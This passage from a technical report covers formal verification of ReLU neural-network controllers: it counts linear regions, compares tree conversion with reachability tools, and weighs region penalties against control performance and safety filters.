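| 0 ≤ p < 1 | −(p + v) | −(p + v) | −(p + v) | −(p + v) | −(p + v) |
| 1 ≤ p ≤ 1.5 | −1 | −(p + v) | −(p + v) | −(p + v) | −(p + v) |
| 1.5 < p ≤ 1.83 | −1 | −(p + v) | 1 | −(p + v) | −(p + v) |
| 1.83 < p ≤ 2 | −1 | −(p + v) | 1 | 1 | −(p + v) |

From each region the mass can reach only some of the others in one step, and once it has slowed down near the target it stays in the middle region. Checking the four sequences of regions is enough to prove that the mass never overshoots the target by more than 0.75.

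Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, found the same effect in a trained controller. They used the same equations of motion and trained a network with layers of eight and four neurons to imitate a predictive controller. Its 12 neurons allow 4,096 activation patterns, but only 32 occur. Over five steps, these 32 regions could form about 34 million sequences, but only eight were possible from a starting box with sides of 0.5.

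Their method describes all reachable states in one formula instead of listing the sequences in advance. The formula has an on/off variable for every neuron at every step, so it grows only linearly with the number of steps (60 variables for five steps). A solver still has to find out which on/off combinations are possible. A neuron that is stable over the reachable states would need no variable at any step.

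*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) reports region counts for longer sequences of steps. Its algorithm lists a network's regions by moving from each one to its neighbors. One test used a network that predicts the motion of an oscillator with two state variables, not a controller. The network has 248 regions, and ten copies chained together have 33,946, far fewer than 248¹⁰. Each extra step multiplied the number of regions by about 1.7 on average.

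The algorithm visited only 2,735 of the 33,946 regions and took one minute instead of 16. It worked backward from a small set around the oscillator's resting point to find the states that lead there. Because the network is continuous and has a continuous inverse, these states form a single connected set, and the algorithm could ignore regions that do not touch it.

A multi-step proof from a small starting set involves only the regions the system can reach from that set. Removing other regions makes the tree smaller but does not shorten this proof. A proof that the system never leaves the state set has to check every region in it, so removing regions anywhere in the set shortens the proof.

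### A taxiing aircraft with 93,298 regions

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* also gives a closed-loop example of how much computation many regions can require. A controller uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft toward the runway's centerline. One network stands in for the camera, a second is the controller and a third predicts the aircraft's motion. Together they form one ReLU network with only two inputs, the distance from the centerline and the heading error.

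Listing this network's 93,298 regions over the state set took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per region. At that rate, a loop with 1,000 regions would take less than half an hour. The list made it possible to compute sets of states from which the aircraft is certain to settle at one of two resting points. An earlier method would have needed a linear program with about 400,000 variables.

Simplifying the controller alone might not reduce the number of regions to 1,000, because the camera and motion networks also add regions. Simplifying those networks too would make the proof less accurate.

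### Measured gains from converting to a tree

Chang and colleagues measured how much conversion speeds up verification. They trained controllers for the mountain-car task and for balancing a pole on a cart, converted each one to a tree in under 60 seconds, and ran the same solver on the network and on the tree. They checked whether the car reaches the top of the hill within T steps from any starting position between −0.11 and −0.10, and whether the pole is still within 12 degrees of upright after T steps.

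Closed-loop properties were checked in two ways. A one-shot check puts all T steps into one formula, with a copy of the controller for every step. Recursive reachability analysis covers only one or two steps at a time, draws a box around the states the system can reach, and starts again from that box. The boxes include some states that the system cannot reach, so this method can fail to prove a true property, but each formula is much smaller.

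| Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, one hidden neuron | One-shot | Network exceeds 60,000 s beyond 38 steps, tree beyond 64 |
| Pole on a cart | One-shot | Every controller exceeds 60,000 s beyond 10 steps |
| Mountain car, 200 steps | Recursive | Tree up to 21 times faster |
| Pole on a cart, 25 steps | Recursive | Tree up to 2 times faster |

The speed-up in the recursive tests grew with the number of layers, probably because only the network's formula needs extra variables for the hidden neurons.

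Chang and colleagues trained the networks in the ordinary way, without a penalty on the number of regions, so these results show the gain from conversion alone. They do not measure how much faster verification would be for a controller trained to have fewer regions.

A small tree is not always enough for verification to finish in time. The mountain-car tree in the one-shot test has only three leaves, but the solver still timed out beyond 64 steps.

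### When fewer regions help little

The equations of motion can be harder to verify than the controller. The equations for the mountain car and the pole contain sines or cosines, which the solver has to handle at every step, however simple the tree is. The pole's equations are more complicated, which may be one reason why conversion helped less with the pole.

Rough descriptions of the reachable states can also make a proof fail. If the mass starts in the box where |p| and |v| are at most 0.4, only the law u = −(p + v) ever applies, and after ten steps both position and velocity are within about 0.022 of zero. But consider a verifier that encloses the reachable states in a new box after every step. Since p⁺ = 0.5(p + v) and v⁺ = −p both range from −0.4 to 0.4, it gets the same box every time and can never prove that the mass approaches its target. The controller already has a single region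 here, so the only remedy is a more precise description of the reachable states.

Steep control laws cause another problem because they drive neighboring states apart. If we multiply the saturated controller's gain by ten, it still has three regions, but a mass at rest at p = 0.1 now gets a force of −1 and one at p = −0.1 gets a force of 1. One second later their velocities differ by 2, compared with 0.2 under the original gain. The reachable set becomes wider and crosses more region borders at the next step.

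*Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) gives a method for bounding the next states of a linear system in time polynomial in the controller's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the control input per unit change in the state. Combined with a nearly exact method, it was up to 5,000 times faster than a leading general tool. Its bounding boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of the other tool's.

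Penalties that shrink the weights tend to make the controller less steep, so they can speed up closed-loop verification even if they remove no regions.

### Verification without a full conversion

Some verifiers list only the regions that matter for the proof. The method of Ren and colleagues visits only the regions of a barrier certificate that meet the edge of the safe set. Even so, its running time rises steeply with the number of state variables and neurons. These are some of their results for certificates with one hidden layer:

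| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 2 | 32 | 3.9 |
| Nonlinear | 3 | 32 | 5.3 |
| Linear | 4 | 32 | 88 |
| Linear | 4 | 48 | 9,993 |
| Nonlinear | 6 | 20 | 19,842 |

With 32 neurons, the linear system with four state variables took much longer to verify than the nonlinear one with three, although it needed only linear programs. Going from 32 to 48 neurons made verification over 100 times slower, while the limit B(k, 4) on the number of regions grows only about fivefold. The work per region probably also increased. For this type of verifier, using fewer neurons can reduce verification time by a much larger factor than it reduces the number of regions.

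A verifier that lists regions one at a time can also stop at the first violation. The algorithm in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* checked whether four ACAS Xu networks ever report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It found a violation in two networks after 0.01 seconds each, and took 20 and 32 seconds to verify that the other two had none. This test covered single decisions, not the closed loop.

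Mixed-integer programs don't need a list of regions. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses one to prove that a controlled system settles at its target. The method chooses a candidate Lyapunov function based on sampled states, and a solver searches the whole set of interest for a state where the function fails to decrease. If the solver finds one, the method adds it to the samples and chooses a new candidate. Older methods fit a separate piece of the function to every region and work out which regions can follow which, so 30 regions mean up to 900 ordered pairs to check. With the mixed-integer program, the number of unstable neurons matters more than the number of regions.

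Other verifiers work with bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of the leading tools handles control problems. The tool combines the controller, the equations of motion and the Lyapunov function into one function F, and has to prove that F is positive everywhere in a box. It computes an affine function that is never greater than F in the box. If the minimum of this affine function over the box is positive, the proof for that box is complete. Otherwise, the tool splits the box and repeats the computation on each part. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

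One box can contain many regions. For example, the force on the mass is never greater than 1, so if v is at most 1 now, it is at most 2 after the next step. This argument covers three quarters of the large box, including parts of all three regions, so those parts don't need to be checked separately. Only the strip where v is above 1 needs further checking.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) extend this approach to many time steps in *Closing the Loop*. Their tool, CLIPPER, bounds the controller and the equations of motion together. If the bounds are too loose, it can split the range of a state variable at any step or fix a neuron as on or off, and it picks the option with the greatest expected improvement. The next table compares CLIPPER with two tools that use mixed-integer programs (OvertPoly and OVERTVerify) and with CORA, which describes reachable states with more flexible shapes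 than boxes. Times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 111 | 60.4 |
| Oscillator (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | unsupported | unsupported | no proof |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight true statements in the full benchmark set, and none of the tools proved the other two. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that CORA was faster on the unicycle because the unicycle's reachable set rotates, and a rotated set fits poorly into a box.

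Akinwande and colleagues also tried two other, more precise approximations of the unicycle's equations of motion. With the same controller, these made the volume of the reachable set after 15 steps about 3.3 times smaller, but the computation took about seven times as long. A controller with fewer regions would not remove the error that comes from approximating these equations. Such a controller might help the mixed-integer tools more, because they need an on/off variable for each unstable neuron at every step.

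### No test of the whole procedure

No published study seems to train a controller with a penalty on its regions, convert it exactly and then verify the closed loop. Yang and colleagues and the SEEV paper penalize pattern changes and verify the resulting networks, but these networks are safety certificates and models of motion, not controllers. Chang and colleagues convert and verify controllers but train them in the ordinary way. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) describes controllers by their linear regions during training to make them correct, not to reduce the number of regions.

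A useful experiment would train two controllers for the same task, one with a penalty and one without, and verify each as a network and as a tree. Comparing the two trees would show the gain from fewer regions, and comparing each tree with its network would show the gain from conversion. The experiment should also run a bound-based tool such as CLIPPER on both networks, since it might finish before the conversion does.

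## What fewer regions cost in control performance

A controller with fewer regions can be quick to verify but control the system badly, because it has fewer affine laws to approximate the best control law for the task. Where it departs from that law, the system may settle less accurately, take longer to settle or come closer to its limits. The loss depends on the shape of the best law, and is zero if the controller can represent that law exactly with the regions it has.

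### How many pieces a control law needs

Suppose the best law is a smooth function of one state variable on an interval of length l, and its second derivative is at most M in size. If we divide the interval into N equal pieces and join points on the curve with straight lines, the error is at most

M · l² / (8N²)

For sin(x) between 0 and π, M is 1 and l is π. The largest error is then about 0.077 with 4 pieces and 0.0048 with 16, so using four times as many pieces makes the error 16 times smaller.

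With d state variables, the same number of pieces, N, has to cover d directions, so the error falls only roughly as N^(−2/d). The next table shows how many times more pieces a more accurate controller needs.

| State variables | To halve the error | To divide the error by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 100 |
| 6 | 8 | 1,000 |

These rates apply to control laws that curve in every direction. Saturated linear feedback can be represented exactly with only three pieces, and predictive controllers for linear systems are already piecewise affine. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* includes such a controller for the mass used as an example throughout this report, with the same equations of motion and a force of at most 1. The controller's exact law has 115 regions.

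Most of those regions matter only far from the target. The predictive controller minimizes the sum of p² + v² + 0.1u² over time, and near the target its law is about u = −(0.62p + 1.27v). Starting at rest at p = 1, the sum is 2.06 with this controller and 3.2 with the saturated controller, which uses u = −(p + v). Clipping the predictive controller's near-target law to the range from −1 to 1 also takes only three regions, and from this start it matches the optimal sum. The saturated controller therefore does worse because of its gain, not its number of regions.

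*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* also gives a formula for a network size that always suffices for a given accuracy. At a fixed width, halving the error multiplies the formula's depth parameter by 2^(d/2), the same factor as in the table. But the formula covers the worst case, so developers can't use it to find how small a controller may be. With the published constants for the mass, one sufficient size for a control law with 115 regions is about 16 million layers of up to 729 neurons.

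### Predictive controllers with a limited number of regions

The clearest measurements of the trade-off come from controllers that are lists of affine laws, not neural networks. Holaza, Takács and colleagues (2014), in *Nearly Optimal Simple Explicit MPC Controllers with Stability and Feasibility Guarantees*, simplify a predictive controller with many regions. They first compute a second controller with a shorter prediction horizon, which has fewer regions. They then keep these regions and refit the affine law in each to minimize the squared difference from the original controller, integrated over the region.

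The refitted laws must still keep the states and inputs within their limits. In each region, these conditions are linear in the state, so imposing them at the region's corners is enough. A similar condition at the corners can guarantee that the system settles at its target.

Holaza and colleagues tested the method on an unstable system with two state variables and on a pendulum on a cart, which has four. They compared the average cost over 10,000 starting states for the first system and the average settling time over 100 simulations for the pendulum.

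| System | Regions | Loss before refitting | Loss after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables (original: 127 regions) | 3 | 60.8% | 25.1% |
| | 5 | 32.9% | 18.0% |
| | 11 | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| | 17 | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| Pendulum on a cart (original: 943 regions) | 35 | 159.4% | 59.4% |
| | 117 | 43.8% | 15.6% |
| | 273 | 9.4% | 6.3% |

In the first system, controllers with 17 regions performed almost as well as those with 127. The pendulum still took 6.3% longer to settle with 273 regions. This is consistent with the greater demands of controlling four state variables, although the two systems' measures of performance loss are not directly comparable. Refitting the smallest controllers removed more than half of their loss without adding regions, so two controllers with the same number of regions can perform very differently.

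Training a ReLU network adjusts the regions and the laws together, which could give better results than keeping the regions fixed. But a ReLU network is always continuous, while the refitted laws may jump at the borders between regions. Holaza and colleagues point out that requiring continuity limits how much the error can be reduced.

A small network may have more linear regions than the predictive controller it replaces. In one test by Fabiani and Goulart, a network with four inputs and 40 hidden neurons replaced a control law with 2,235 regions. The network's largest control error was 0.002, and the average cost rose by only about one part in a million. Hanin and Rolnick's rough estimate for random networks, N^d / d! for N neurons and d inputs, gives about 107,000 regions over the whole input space, almost 50 times as many as the original law. The network saves memory, but converting it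 could produce a larger tree than the original controller.

### From control error to lasting deviation

An error in the control input moves the system away from its intended path, and feedback then removes part of the deviation at each step. Consider a loop with one state variable, where x is the deviation from the target and e is the control error:

x′ = 0.9x + 0.5e

If e is never larger than E, each step adds at most 0.5E and keeps 90% of the earlier deviation. The deviation can therefore build up to 0.5E · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5E. With the sine law, this limit is 0.39 for 4 pieces and 0.024 for 16. The system reaches the limit only if the error stays at its maximum and always pushes in the same direction. The limit is higher for a loop that corrects itself more slowly, and would be 50E if the loop kept 99% of the deviation at each step.

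Fabiani and Goulart use this argument to prove that a system with a ReLU controller settles near its target if the largest control error is small enough. In *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022), they extend the result to linear systems whose equations of motion can vary within known limits. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* improves the result for systems with fixed equations. It shows that the neighborhood in which the system settles shrinks in proportion to the error, whereas the earlier proof showed only that it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the error. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 makes the guaranteed neighborhood 100 times smaller instead of 10 times.

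Such guarantees can be very loose. For the mass, the published constants guarantee only that the final distance from the target is at most about 850 times the largest control error. But near the target, where the predictive controller is linear, adding up the effects of past errors limits the deviation in position to about 1.6 times the largest error. A simplified controller may therefore still work well even if it fails a test based on such a guarantee.

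Errors far from the target do less lasting harm. If e in the example is never larger than 0.1 times |x|, then |x′| is at most 0.95|x|, and the system still converges to its target exactly. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* therefore allows larger errors farther from the target by rescaling the network's input and output according to the state. The rescaling is not piecewise affine, so it would rule out affine leaves. Weighting states near the target more heavily in the training loss has a similar purpose and keeps the controller convertible.

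### Sharper changes of gain

A controller with few pieces has to change its gain in larger steps. With 4 pieces, the slope of the approximated sine law falls from 0.37 to −0.37 at the top of the curve, a change of 0.75. With 16 pieces, the largest change is 0.20. The control input doesn't jump at the border between two pieces, but the gain does. Moving back and forth across the border can therefore make a system unstable even if the law on each side would be stable on its own.

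Gain errors also shrink more slowly than control errors as pieces are added. Going from 4 pieces to 16 cuts the largest error in the sine law's value by a factor of 16, but the largest error in its slope by a factor of only about four. Two of Fabiani and Goulart's networks failed the condition on how sharply the error may vary, one of them by a factor of ten, but passed the condition on the largest control error. The slower decrease in gain errors may help explain this.

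### Why performance measures disagree

Suppose controller A has a control error of 0.05 at every state, while controller B has an error of 0.2 in 1% of the states, all far from the target, and no error elsewhere. The mean squared error is 0.0025 for A and 0.0004 for B, so B fits better on average. B also settles exactly at the target, while A keeps a small offset. But A has the smaller worst-case error, and if B's errors occur next to a wall, B may hit the wall when A would not.

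A small error in the control input often changes the cost very little. The cost curve is flat at an unconstrained optimum, so a small error raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of the error. An error of 0.002 then raises the cost by an amount on the order of 0.000004, which is consistent with the tiny losses that Fabiani and Goulart measured.

Limits on inputs and states don't allow the same tolerance, because predictive controllers often operate exactly at a limit, where even a tiny error can cause a violation. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* avoids violations of input limits by moving the training targets inward. For example, if the motor's limit is 1 and the network's error is at most 0.02, the targets can stop at 0.98, but the controller then never quite uses the motor's full force.

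The usual imitation loss gives the network no feedback on constraints or performance. *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* (2023) replaces it with a loss based on the predictive controller's own optimization problem. Developers who combine imitation with a region penalty could use such a loss to concentrate the remaining regions on states where errors would violate constraints or reduce performance.

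A controller that performs well on average can still perform badly from a few starting states. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Piecewise Affine Systems with Feasibility Guarantees* (2024) tests a controller in which a learned policy makes the discrete choices and an optimizer computes the continuous inputs. Over 1,000 starting states, its control cost was on average 0.37% above the optimum. The median excess was zero, but the largest was 36%.

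The error at recorded states can also understate the error between them. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error everywhere by adding two terms. One is the largest error at the training states. The other is the distance to the nearest training state, multiplied by the sum of the two controllers' Lipschitz constants. Suppose the first term is 0.02, the Lipschitz constants sum to 4 and the developer can accept a total error of 0.1. Every state must then lie within 0.02 of a training state. On a box with sides of length 4, a regular grid needs about 20,000 training states for two state variables and 1.6 billion for four.

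Alsmeier and colleagues use hyperbolic tangent networks instead of ReLU networks, and in their pendulum test the largest training errors were much larger than the typical ones. For ReLU controllers, Fabiani and Goulart compute the largest error exactly by solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes in their tests.

Return need not rise with region count. All the network shapes that Cohan and colleagues trained came close to the best known rewards on their tasks, although the largest had six times as many neurons as the smallest. Performance can also be measured by the size of the certified set, which contains the states for which a verifier proves the required property. This size depends on the verifier and the certificate as well as on the controller, so a controller with a higher return can have a smaller certified set.

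### Measuring the trade-off

To measure how much a region penalty reduces control performance, a developer has to compare controllers whose training differs only in the penalty. The following procedure does this.

1. Fix the task, the state set, the network's shape, the number of training steps and the property to prove.
2. Train without the penalty and with about five penalty strengths, each three to ten times the previous one. Use at least five random seeds per setting.
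3. Count the linear regions exactly over the whole state set, up to a chosen limit.
4. Run all controllers from the same starting states. Record the average return, the worst returns and every constraint violation.
5. Measure the certified set with the same verifier and the same kind of certificate each time.
6. Record the total time for conversion and verification. Keep runs that reach the time limit in the results and report how many there were, since leaving them out would make the slowest settings look fast.
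7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with smaller networks trained without the penalty, and give them as much tuning as the penalized ones.

The last step shows whether the penalty achieves more than simply using fewer neurons. With three smaller sizes, the procedure takes 45 training runs.

Training can introduce the penalty gradually, so that the controller first learns the task. *BernBRS* (2026) does this for a controller with 17 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs. Its penalty acts on the width of the interval that contains the possible control inputs, not on the number of regions. The penalty's strength rises from zero to its full value between 10% and 60% of training. The finished controller had an average return of 4,339, with a spread of 386, over ten episodes. To measure how much such a penalty lowers the return, a developer needs the return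 of the same network trained without it.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a useful method for the fifth step. The certificate is a function of the state, and the certified set contains the states where this function is below some level. The program tries a higher level if the verifier succeeds and a lower one if it fails. The study compares the certified set before training, after training only the certificate, and after training the controller and certificate together. Without the certificate-only case, a developer could credit the controller for an improvement that comes from a better certificate.

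Li and colleagues report that certified training for control produced a quadrotor model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples from a verifier.

**All the numbers in the next table are invented.** They show how the results might look if verification took 12 seconds per region and stopped after 48 hours.

| Hypothetical controller | Regions | Return | Certified share of the state set | Verification time |
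|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 40,000 | 100 | unknown | over 48 hours |
| Weak penalty | 6,000 | 99 | 80% | 20 hours |
| Medium penalty | 900 | 96 | 85% | 3 hours |
| Strong penalty | 60 | 82 | 45% | 12 minutes |
| Smaller network, no penalty | 700 | 94 | 78% | 2 hours 20 minutes |

If the developer retrains every day and can verify overnight, the medium penalty is the best choice. If the controller needs only one proof before years of use, 20 hours of verification is acceptable, and the weak penalty gives a higher return but a slightly smaller certified set. If verification must finish within an hour, only the strong penalty is feasible. Its proof covers less than half of the state set, so a faster verifier may help more than a simpler controller.

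If returns typically vary by three points between seeds, the results don't show that the medium penalty is better than the smaller network. The smaller network would then be more practical, because it has no penalty strength to tune.

### A simple controller or a safety filter

One view is that extra return from an unverified controller has no guaranteed value, because test runs cannot rule out rare failures. After 1,000 independent runs without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level. If an accident is unacceptable, a controller with a return of 96 and a proof is worth more than one with a return of 100 and no proof. A small tree also lets engineers repeat the proof after every change.

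One objection to using fewer regions is that a controller can be simple enough to verify but too cautious or too slow to be useful. The pendulum controller with 35 regions took 59% longer to settle than the original. Simplicity can also make some proofs harder. Schildbach, Zeilinger and colleagues observe in *A Method for Input-to-state Stabilization of Low-Complexity Model Predictive Controllers* that approximate predictive controllers can be very simple, but that guaranteeing stability often requires rather high complexity. They keep the controller simple and stabilize it with a separate scheme that combines its planned inputs with the plan from the previous step.

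A safety filter uses a similar idea. It checks each control input before the system applies it and replaces any input that would lead to a state from which the system can no longer stay safe. Suppose the mass must never pass p = 2, and a complex controller outputs zero force at p = 1 and v = 1. One step later the mass would be at p = 2 with a speed of 1, and full braking would not stop it until p = 2.5. The filter can instead apply a force of −0.4, which brings the mass to p = 1.8 with a speed of 0.6. Full braking then turns it around at about p = 1.98. Because the safety proof covers the filter, the controller behind it can have any number of regions.

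*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that training behind a perfect safety filter can eventually reach the same return as the best policy that never violates the safety limits. A perfect filter changes an input only if that input would take the system out of the largest set in which it can stay safe. *FAITH* (2026) also trains a task policy behind a filter, with no safety term in the reward, so safety and return don't compete within one network.

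Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to stay within walls and, in one task, avoid pillars. The first simulates the proposed input followed by a fallback maneuver and accepts the input if the car can still come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered policies. The second filter uses a learned estimate of which states are safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred in training without a filter.

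A filter that is too restrictive can reduce performance, and a policy trained without the filter may keep producing unsafe inputs, so that the system switches back and forth between the policy's inputs and the filter's. The simulating filter also needs an accurate model and enough computing time at every step. According to Oh and colleagues, computing the largest safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. If a neural certificate describes the safe set instead, a verifier has to check the certificate network. The edge penalty of Zhang and colleagues is useful here because it reduces the number of regions in the certificate rather than in the controller.

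This kind of filter also guarantees only safety. The filtered mass never passes p = 2, but a bad controller could leave it at p = 1.9 forever. Proving that the system reaches a target in time requires including the controller in the proof, which is easier if the controller is simple. A filter is the better choice when safety is the only property to prove and a reliable fallback exists, such as coming to a stop.
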